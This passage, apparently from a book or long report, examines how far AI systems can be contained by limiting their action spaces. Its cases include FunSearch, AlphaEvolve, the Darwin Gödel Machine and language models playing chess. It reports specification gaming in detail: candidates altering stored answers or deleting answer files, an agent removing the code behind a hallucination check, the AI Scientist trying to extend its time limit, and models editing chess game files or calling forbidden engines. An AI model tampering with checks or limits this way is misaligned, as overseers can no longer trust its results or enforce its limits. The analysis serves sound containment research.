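Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same construction to AI in a paper that circulated from 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2021. They replace the deleted file with an operation that harms people, and conclude that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will do harm. They then assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input includes the state of the world. They argue that, under this assumption, nobody can compute when to let the machine act, so strict containment is impossible.

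They acknowledge that engineers prove properties of restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. They object that a machine under such restrictions could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a rebuttal from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have verified software as large as an operating system. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms. CSER accepts that a complex program may still have consequences that nobody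 foresees in practice.

The reply is right about what the theorem proves. Alfonseca and colleagues reach their conclusion from the theorem by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. But a person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, and that doesn't make the person unpredictable in principle. Still, the candidates in a search over programs are harder to verify than the software that engineers usually check, because nobody wrote them with verification in mind.

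The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but designers can still use one that sometimes answers "don't know" and discard every program that gets this answer. A very cautious checker could accept only programs built from arithmetic and list operations. It would never let through a program that deletes a file, but it would also reject a great many harmless programs, and the designer would in effect be back to a small language.

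A time limit also makes the question answerable. Running a program for 100 seconds shows whether it deletes a file in that time, though the program has to run somewhere that a deleted file does no harm.

### The sandbox in place of the list

Most searches over programs rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to prevent the code it runs from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox restricts what the interpreter will do for a program, whatever the program contains. For example, no program can send an email from a computer without a network connection, and nobody has to read the program to know this. The designer lists permitted effects instead of trying to list harmless programs. Those effects might include reading one folder, using up to four gigabytes of memory and running for up to ten minutes.

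This avoids Rice's theorem, because the designer no longer has to predict what the program will try to do. But the argument now depends heavily on faithful execution. A sandbox is software too, so it can have the kind of faults Dullien studies, and people can misconfigure it, as breaches of live systems in 2026 showed.

A sandbox also gives protection only during testing. When the search ends, somebody uses the winning program outside it, perhaps with full access to files and networks. *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, a survey of AI systems for research, lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among the applications of one program search described below. A program put to those uses has to behave well outside the sandbox too.

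Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, retell an experiment in which self-copying computer programs passed a test without having the property it was meant to check. To block mutations that made programs copy themselves faster, the experimenters tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded it if it outpaced its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, and they went back to copying quickly outside it. No program had to understand that it was being tested, because the test discarded faster mutants unless they happened to pause on those inputs.

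### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write candidate programs. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and three different points lie on a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of three.

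Two coordinates give nine points, and the largest set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Eight coordinates give 3⁸ = 6,561 points. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later program for the same problem, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of those points at about 10⁷⁷⁹.

FunSearch searches for a short Python function that gives every point a priority, rather than searching among these sets directly. A fixed program then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. With two coordinates, the order doesn't affect the size of the set, because any three points that are not on a line rule out only three of the other six, so the program can always add a fourth point but never a fifth. With eight coordinates, a bad order fills the set with points that block many others.

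The language model can rewrite only the priority function, which usually has no more than 10 to 20 lines. In each round, FunSearch gives the model some of the better functions found so far and prompts it for a new version. An evaluator runs the new function to build the set, then scores the set by size. If the program finishes quickly enough and without an obvious error, it goes into a database that supplies examples for later rounds.

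As long as the fixed code, which the model may not change, runs as written, it guarantees a set without lines even when the priority function is nonsensical. The model's mistakes can make the set small but not invalid.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives the main result as a set of 512 points with eight coordinates each, where the previous best had 496. Alex Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that the language models his team used were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The improvement came from many rounds of small changes to code.

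The researchers read the winning programs and noticed that some of the code treated certain rearrangements of the coordinates as equivalent, so they restricted a related search to constructions with that symmetry. In this much smaller space, FunSearch quickly found larger constructions, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow.

That bound applies to a number C such that the largest set with n coordinates has roughly Cⁿ points when n is large. The 512-point set shows that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. The program in *X-evolve* later raised the lower bound to 2.2203, and mathematicians have proved that C is at most 2.756.

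### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, lets the language model change far more of the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
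| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Candidates the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| What the model sees | Previous solutions | Previous solutions, with detailed context and feedback |

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and, usually, an evaluator that runs each candidate and returns a score. AlphaEvolve repeatedly picks some of the better programs and prompts a language model to write variations. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same loop applied to encryption software, where only the highest-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

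Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several, but it did worse than published results on others.

One success concerns sets that contain a line in every direction, known as Kakeya sets, in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side. For primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

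p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The formula slightly refines an earlier result.

The evaluator could test such a construction only for particular primes. To show that constructions worked in general, the researchers had another AI system, Deep Think, write proofs. In one case they also had a third system, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Like the exact check in AlphaTensor, a checked proof can be trusted no matter how AlphaEvolve found the construction.

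Like DreamCoder's abbreviations, a hint from the user can change what the search finds without adding anything to the search space. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first produced only constructions much larger than the best known. When the researchers mentioned in the prompt that a smaller size was possible, it immediately began finding better ones and eventually reached that size. A designer who relies on a dangerous program being hard to find therefore has to consider what the model already knows and what people tell it.

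*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. Other people can now run such searches themselves, so the quality of the sandbox depends on whoever sets it up.

### Exploiting the score

A program search often finds code that scores well without doing the job. An early example is GenProg, which used an evolutionary algorithm to repair bugs in software. Lehman and colleagues report that the tests for one faulty sorting program checked only whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

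In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted those files. Because of how the test handled missing files, that candidate and all the others then received perfect scores.

Only the deletion violated the condition that testing a candidate must be harmless. A program that returns an empty list is useless, but running it changes nothing else, and a better test would have rejected it. The program that deleted the files changed the computer while the search was still running, which made the scores of other candidates unreliable. A better scoring rule might have ranked that program last, but the files would still have been gone. Denying candidates permission to delete the files would have prevented the damage.

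Georgiev and colleagues report a similar "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems require a function that never drops below zero, which a computer may test at only a limited number of points. Suppose the evaluator checks 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points, so it passes, although it is −1 halfway between each pair. If negative values improve the score, the search may favour such a function. Some evaluators also used a cheap language model to make judgements, and AlphaEvolve exploited its mistakes.

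Some of FunSearch's candidate programs interfered with the scoring program itself. Some altered the data the evaluator gave them. One found the correct answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Novikov suspects that searches over executable code are more prone to such exploits than searches over restricted objects, because code can affect the environment that runs it in many ways.

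| Case | What the program did | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg, sorting | Returned an empty list | Its own output |
| AlphaEvolve | Met a condition only at the points tested | Its own output |
| FunSearch | Changed the stored answer | The scoring program |
| GenProg, stored answers | Deleted the answer files | The scoring of every candidate |

None of these accounts describes an effect outside the computers that did the testing. But they show that putting the whole experiment in a sandbox is not enough to make the results reliable, because the candidate and the evaluator may share that sandbox. It is safer to run the candidate in one sandbox, copy out only its answer, and score that answer somewhere the candidate can't access. This would have protected the stored answers in the FunSearch and GenProg cases, but GenProg's empty list would still have passed.

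Writing a good evaluator can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions. A mathematician who gets a bad result can change the score and try again, but being able to retry is much less reassuring when the program being scored can send messages or spend money.

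### The AI Scientist and its time limits

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people decide which code the model may rewrite. This boundary is harder to maintain when the system runs a whole project. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes code to test them, runs the experiments, and then writes and reviews a paper, for about $15 per paper. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that the system produced hundreds of papers in a week.

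The system could modify the experiment code it started from, and each run had a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This can be explained without malice, since a larger limit would let the experiment finish, and a programmer whose job keeps timing out might well do the same.

The attempt shows that a designer has to put limits where the system can't change them. If the line "stop after 600 seconds" is in a file that the system may edit, a version of the file with 6,000 in place of 600 is another candidate. If the operating system enforces the limit and the system has no permission to change that setting, editing the file makes no difference. The same applies to limits on storage, memory and spending.

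### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems edit themselves as well as their experiments. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will improve its expected performance. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. For example, a new tool may help a programming assistant or confuse it, and the only realistic way to find out is to try it.

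Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proofs with tests. Their system begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software over many steps. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. All its later versions go into an archive, and the system improves them in a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
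2. The parent studies records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature, and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and promising agents go on to larger sets of tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout. The gains came from changes to the software around it, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

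Many of these improvements carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Self-editing also contributed to the progress. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, scores rose early and then levelled off.

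The Darwin Gödel Machine does not meet the closed list condition, because its agents can write tools that did not exist when the run began. DreamCoder also added operations to its own language, but each was shorthand for a combination of harmless ones. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent could already run arbitrary commands, so it had no harmless starting list to preserve. New tools did not necessarily make new effects possible, but they changed which effects the agent could produce reliably.

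Zhang and colleagues contained the agents using parts of the setup that the agents could not edit. They ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits, recorded each change, and monitored what the agents did. The agents also could not edit the code that managed the archive and chose parents. The agents did have limited network access. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they did find tampering with a check.

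The tampering occurred in a side experiment on a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote text that looked like the use of a tool, with invented results, without using the tool. For example, it might write that a program had passed all its tests when nobody had run them. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in its records whenever it used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use. Agents scored up to 2 points for using real tools and avoiding imitations.

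One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing how often the model invented results. Another scored the full 2 after only two rounds of changes because it had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the check relied on records produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could rewrite. The check would be secure only if those records came from a part of the system that the agent could not change, such as the software that carries out each tool request.

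Newer systems leave fewer parts fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of between rounds of testing. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A designer can allow all this and still keep the sandbox and the score fixed. Reviewing every change before it takes effect is harder with Live-SWE-Agent, because it makes the changes during the task.

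### Searches that produce searchers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry, that a powerful search may return or create something that acts like an agent even if the search itself does nothing but maximize a score. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the original search the base optimizer. A program it produces is a mesa-optimizer if that program itself searches for ways to raise some score. They warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer.

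The argument has several steps, some much better supported than others. A general-purpose language certainly contains programs that search, since people often write them. A base optimizer may also favor such programs. Suppose it is looking for a program that finds the way out of 1,000 different mazes. A program could store 1,000 routes, but one that explores each maze and picks the shortest path is much shorter and also works on new mazes.

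Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", in which every candidate is itself a search program. The evaluator gives each candidate a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the best mathematical object found so far, then scores the candidate by the quality of the best object it finds. In that time, a candidate may try millions of possibilities, far more than the language model could write out one by one. Candidates are often good at different stages of the search, with some making large improvements early and others making fine adjustments near the end.

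The users of these programs asked for searchers and specified what to look for. An inner search that looks for something else would be more worrying. In the maze example, suppose that all 1,000 exits are in the top right corner. A program that looks for the shortest path to that corner gets a perfect score. In a new maze with its exit on the left, the same program still takes the shortest path to the top right corner and misses the exit. A program that looks for the exit would also get a perfect score on the original mazes, so the scores give the base optimizer no basis for choosing between the two.

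A program that confuses a corner with an exit is unreliable, but not dangerous in the way Bostrom feared. For that, an inner searcher would need an aim that extends beyond the task, enough knowledge of the world to pursue it, and some way to act on it. It might then behave well during testing as part of a plan. The self-copying programs that paused during tests show that selection can produce different behaviour inside and outside a test, but those programs responded in a fixed way to certain inputs and did not plan.

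The other cases here provide little evidence for this last step, in which a search produces a program with a lasting aim of its own. The FunSearch program that altered the stored answer was raising the score it was selected for, not pursuing some other goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do plan, but that ability comes from a language model that people supplied at the start, and the agent that removed the markers was also raising its assigned score. These examples show that program searches can favor programs that themselves search, and can produce programs that exploit the scores used to select them.

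Readable code makes such an aim easier to look for, although Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs from search mode are hard to interpret. Finding such an aim is harder still in a neural network, where training searches over the values of millions or billions of numbers instead of lines of code. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with this case. A language model that writes candidates for a program search is itself trained this way, so a designer who can read every candidate may still know little about the model that wrote them.

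An inner searcher still has to act through the same interpreter as any other program. Suppose a program search produced a chess player that planned ahead for purposes nobody intended. If the player could only send moves to a rules engine, it could play strangely or lose on purpose, but it could not edit a file. If it ran as ordinary code with access to the computer that stored the game, it could change the position on the board without making a move.

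## The same game of chess given to language models in two ways

Researchers can keep the game of chess fixed and change only what a player can do. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, held a tournament in which language models could affect the board only by naming a legal move. The same year, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research published a study of language models that played chess through a command line, where they could also change files. Two models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, appear in both.

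### A harness that accepts only moves

SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025) describes the rules of the Kaggle tournament, which eight general-purpose language models entered. The models received text and had up to 60 minutes for each move. They had no list of legal moves and couldn't use outside tools, such as the chess engine Stockfish. A model that made an illegal move could try again three times, and it lost the game if all three tries failed.

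The model played through a harness. According to Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* documentation, the harness extracts a move from the model's reply, compares it with the legal moves, and passes it to a rules engine, which updates the position. The harness accepts loose notation. If White has knights on b1 and f3 that can both reach d2, and the model writes only "Nd2", the harness picks one of the knights at random, so the move is legal but may not match the model's choice.

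If a model replies with a page of strategy and a knight move, only the knight move reaches the board. If it replies with a command to delete a file, the harness finds no legal move and prompts it again. White's first reply can therefore affect the game in only 21 ways, by making one of the 20 legal moves or by using up an attempt. AlphaZero's rules engine removes illegal moves before the program chooses, while this harness rejects them afterwards, but in both cases only legal moves reach the board.

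The models needed their moves checked for legality. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025), Chess.com's report on the first round, says Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games to o3 because it failed to find a legal move. None of the games lasted more than eight moves. At times Kimi K2 could tell where the pieces stood but not how they moved. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the competition to illegal moves. o3 won the competition, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4 by 4–0 each, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

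In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) later had newer models play 40 games against each opponent under similar rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and o3 came third. Gemini's chess rating was 1,325 points above the weakest model's, though the harness limited both to the same moves.

A legality check can also make a model play better. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to check moves for each of 145 text games, including chess, and revise it whenever the game rejected a move. The finished programs let no illegal move through in ten test runs of 1,000 steps per game. With a checker rejecting its illegal moves, Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. The evidence that these checkers are correct comes only from test runs, whereas the Kaggle rules engine applies the actual rules of chess to every move.

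The guarantee covered only the board. The organisers planned to show each model's reasoning on a livestream, so text that the harness kept out of the game could still reach viewers. They could have read a threat to the opponent, for example, even though it would not have affected the position.

### A command line beside the board

A command line lets an agent type instructions to the operating system and read the replies. In a chess task, one command might submit a move, while others list, read or change files. If the agent can change the files that store the game, it can alter the game without making a move.

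Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research studied such a setup in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). Specification gaming means scoring well through an action that developers or users did not intend. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which compares its own experiment with Palisade's, summarises the results. When facing defeat by Stockfish, reasoning models such as o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 changed the stored game or related files in a substantial share of trials. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

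The command line lets a model reach far more arrangements of the board than legal moves do. From the starting position, White's legal moves lead to 20 positions. Suppose a file records what stands on each of the 64 squares. Each square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities, so a single command that rewrites the file can produce any of 13⁶⁴, or about 10⁷¹, arrangements. Most of them could never arise in a real game. The proof that legal moves always lead to chess positions doesn't cover them, because rewriting a file isn't a legal move.

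The Q\*bert network needed a bug to get its enormous scores, but an agent with permission to change the file doesn't need one, because the operating system is working as documented when it makes the change. The *intended* action space is the set of actions the designer has in mind, here chess moves. The *granted* action space is the set of actions the interpreter will carry out, here every command the agent has permission to run. The output guarantee applies to the granted space, so here it doesn't guarantee anything about the board.

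### Reasoning training and rates of gaming

Palisade's reasoning models differed from the others in more than their training to reason. They came from different developers and may have been better at using a computer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. One pair was DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

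In every pair, the second model gamed its task more often than the first across eight tasks, none of which involved chess. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%. The smallest was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest.

This supports Palisade's finding that reasoning models interfere more readily, though greater skill probably explains part of the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some models without the extra training made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit anything. A wide action space may look safe with a weak model only because the model can't use most of it.

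### Newer agents and a forbidden chess engine

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a related task. Each agent had to win a game of chess or Go against another model, starting from a favourable position. The opponent's configuration revealed how to reach a game engine. Finding this information did not count as cheating, but trying to call the engine did, even if the call failed.

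Grok 4.7 cheated in all its games, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, GPT-6 Astra in 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not cheat in any of theirs. A low rate in these games is weak evidence of how a model behaves in other work, since DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated every time in several other categories, including creative writing.

These agents did something different from Palisade's, because an agent that consults a chess engine can still play a legal game. A rules engine would accept every move, since it checks only whether the move is legal and not where it came from. Kaggle therefore needed a separate ban on tools to prevent this.

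Phan and colleagues also ran six of the models in two harnesses, the model developer's own and a general-purpose one called Terminus-2. The table shows the share of chess and Go games in which each model cheated.

| Model | Developer's harness | General harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 57.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.6% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.3% | 96.7% |
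| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The rate of cheating depends on the harness as well as the model. A designer who sees no cheating from Claude Opus 5 in one harness can't assume that it won't cheat in another. The general harness doesn't always increase cheating, since Kimi K3 cheated less in it.

Even if the harness stays the same, a test that finds no cheating gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on the action space. An agent that would cheat in 7% of games still has about a one-in-twenty chance of playing 40 games without cheating. Kaggle's limit on the action space made editing the board impossible, so no sample of games was needed to rule it out.

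### Whether the agents were really cheating

One objection is that the instructions may have invited the interference. There is good evidence that wording matters. Dean Valentine wrote a chess task in which agents had to beat the best current chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that agents had to demonstrate their chess ability with other players. An agent told to defeat the best algorithms might reasonably conclude that its user cares about the win but not how it happens. A cheating rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will do with another.

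Clearer instructions help, but they don't change which actions a model can take. Phan and colleagues added reminders such as "Don't cheat!" to their tasks, which often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash even scored higher after a reminder to do its own work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models to avoid a particular exploit usually reduced gaming but did not end it. They add that designers of real systems won't know every exploit in advance, so their warnings will be less specific.

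Palisade's choice of opponent is also open to criticism. Google, which launched the Kaggle tournament, writes in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that engines like Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt", so a model told to beat Stockfish has no realistic way to succeed by playing chess. That may well make interference more common, but interference also happens in games that aren't hopeless. Several agents in the later *CheatBench* called the engine even though they had started from a favourable position against another language model.

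The hardest objection to dismiss is that the designers had permitted the commands. If someone asks a model to win and gives it write access to the game, it is debatable whether using that access breaks any rule. Phan and colleagues similarly criticise Valentine's task for leaving it unclear whether agents may use an engine. In their own tasks, they try to make it obvious from the context that honest work is expected.

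The objection matters a great deal for judging an agent's honesty. It is also correct about containment, where it makes the designer's position worse, because nothing prevented the agent from changing the stored game, whether or not it had reason to think it should leave the game alone. A designer who believed that the agent could only move pieces was wrong about the interpreter, so the faithful execution condition failed. A designer who knew what the commands could do, but would accept only positions reached by legal play, had not met the safe combinations condition, since one permitted command was enough to violate it. Palisade's researchers were looking for this behaviour. The gap is more dangerous for a developer who grants a command line because it is useful for many tasks and still thinks of the result as a chess player.

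### An experiment that changes only the interface

The two arrangements differ in too many ways to show how much of the models' behaviour is due to the interface. Kaggle's models played other language models, while Palisade's played Stockfish, and the instructions also differed. Most of the models were different too. Although o3 and DeepSeek R1 played in both, they had different opponents and instructions each time.

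A better experiment would change only the interface. It would use the same version of each model, the same starting positions, the same opponent and the same instructions, apart from the sentence explaining how to submit a move.

| Interface | What the model can do | Ways to change the stored position |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | Reply with text, from which a harness extracts a move | Legal moves |
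| Commands, with the game elsewhere | Run commands on its own computer and send moves to another | Legal moves |
| Commands, with the game on the same computer | Run commands on the computer that stores the game | Legal moves and changes to files |

The opponent's engine would run on a separate computer that the model can't reach. An agent with a command line could still write its own small chess program, so the instructions should state whether that is allowed. Researchers could test the first two objections by running every version against both a beatable opponent and an unbeatable one, using neutral wording and wording that stresses winning with each.

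The researchers would record attempts to interfere with the game separately from actual changes to the position. The first two interfaces should allow no illegal changes if the checking software works and the computers stay separated. Agents could still try, especially with the second interface, where they can look for the stored game but not reach it. If agents using the second interface try about as often as agents on the shared computer, then moving the game protected the board but did not make agents more willing to play by the rules.

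## Assistants that call tools and write code

A language model only produces text, and becomes an agent when a harness carries out some of that text. Kaggle's harness carried out only legal chess moves, while Palisade's carried out any command the model had permission to run. Developers of general assistants have been moving towards harnesses like Palisade's, mainly because assistants with more ways to act finish more tasks.

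### From function calls to the screen

The narrowest arrangement is the function call. The developer lists the tools the model can use and describes what each does and which details it needs. A weather tool, for example, might need the name of a city. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details, usually in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The harness checks that the tool is on the list, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. A request for any other tool has no effect, just as an illegal move never reached Kaggle's board.

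Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, describe how action spaces have widened from there.

| Kind of action | What the agent does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Fills in predefined requests | Safer, because their scope is restricted | Calls don't share stored results, and tool descriptions are awkward to work with |
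| Code | Runs scripts, often in Python | Can store results, repeat steps and choose between cases | Errors, and dependence on the sandbox |
| Curated commands | Uses a simplified command line or programming environment | Less text for the model to process | Somebody has to design and maintain the interface |
| Screen control | Views screenshots, moves the mouse and types | Works with any program that has a screen | Slow, fragile and exposed to hidden instructions |
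| Robot control | Makes continuous movements | Acts in the physical world | Slow, and skills from simulation may not carry over |

A wider action space doesn't always mean a longer list of actions. An assistant that operates a computer with a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screen can click in 2,073,600 places and press about a hundred keys. A designer could list all these actions, but the list would not show what the assistant can do, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The same click may close an advertisement or confirm a bank transfer. The transition function has to describe every program on the computer and every website it can open, so the reachable set includes nearly everything a person could do at the same computer.

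*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) still describes JSON calls, which are a narrower interface than code, as the dominant interface in deployed agents. It notes that Cloudflare's platform for building agents already offers code execution as its native way to use tools, though only as an experimental feature.

### Tools that users add

An assistant that calls functions is limited to a closed list of tools as long as its developer decides which tools exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a small program that presents one or more tools in a standard form. Users can connect their assistants to these servers, so an assistant's developer may never see the complete list of tools.

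*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. The last group's share of downloads grew from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a person may download a tool and never use it, and the data don't include tools that companies keep private.

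Adding a general-purpose tool can undo an earlier restriction. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool with an access key. If a designer removes the Drive tool but leaves the browser tool and its login details, ChatGPT can still reach the Drive, much as disabling the robot arm's gripper did not remove the gripper's effect.

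The list of tools may also grow faster than people can review it. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and in 62% of those created in February 2026. People presumably still decided what to build in most cases, and Stein treats tools conceived and written by AI systems as a future possibility. An agent that could connect itself to such tools would extend its own action space during a run.

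### Why developers let assistants write code

Suppose an assistant has to find the cheapest of 200 flights. With function calls, it may need to request the price of each flight separately, and every reply passes through the model. With code, the model writes a short loop that fetches all the prices and returns only the lowest. Wang and colleagues named this approach CodeAct and in 2024 reported success rates up to 20% higher than with other action formats.

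Later comparisons also mostly favor writing code, although the size of the gain varies. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) tested two agents of the same design on tasks with map data. The agent that wrote code was right 97.14% of the time, and the one that made function calls was right 85.71% of the time. The function-calling agent's accuracy fell sharply on complex tasks, but it ran more steadily and needed slightly fewer rounds of execution per task. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared ordinary MCP calls with scripts. Scripts raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and 19.3 for a Nemotron model, but the 2.5-point gain for a Gemma model could have been due to chance. Scripts also cut the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, by between 70% and 90%, which gives developers a strong reason to switch because they usually pay by the token.

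Some of the measured advantage of writing code over calling tools is luck. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared a code-writing agent with a tool-calling agent, both based on GPT-6 Astra, at controlling robots. The code-writing agent solved 96 task instances that the tool-calling agent failed, and failed 36 that the tool-calling agent solved. But in about a quarter of the 96, the code only called a ready-made movement policy, which happened to succeed in that attempt and not in the tool-calling agent's.

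Writing code widens what an assistant can do only if the code can go beyond the assistant's existing tools. A script limited to the same ten tools can only reach states that separate calls could also reach. It is an abbreviation, like the operations DreamCoder added to its language. If the script runs in ordinary Python with access to files and a network, the ten tools no longer limit the assistant, because it has the equivalent of the Run operation from the tiny text language.

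Code can get around limits on individual steps even when the list of tools stays the same. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* describes research in which code running as a separate process bypassed the cap on how many tool calls a model could make per turn. A designer who relied on such a cap, or on a person approving each request, could lose that protection.

### Counting the sequences

An assistant with ten tools that take no arguments can make five calls in 10⁵ = 100,000 different sequences, few enough for a program to check them all. If the user connects an eleventh tool, the number rises to 161,051, including 61,051 new sequences that nobody has reviewed.

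Most real tools need arguments, and some accept free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single 50-token argument in one call has about 10²³⁵ (50,000⁵⁰) possible values, far more than the number of possible chess positions.

As the tiny text language showed, a huge search space can still be safe if its operations only produce text. Free text in a tool call is harder to deal with because its effect depends on who or what receives it. A message may contain a birthday greeting or a password, and text sent to a command line runs as a program.

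Even a tool meant only for reading can send information. To search the web, an assistant has to send its query, and to open a page, it has to send the address, so the words it chooses reach someone else's computer.

### Permission to read and permission to send

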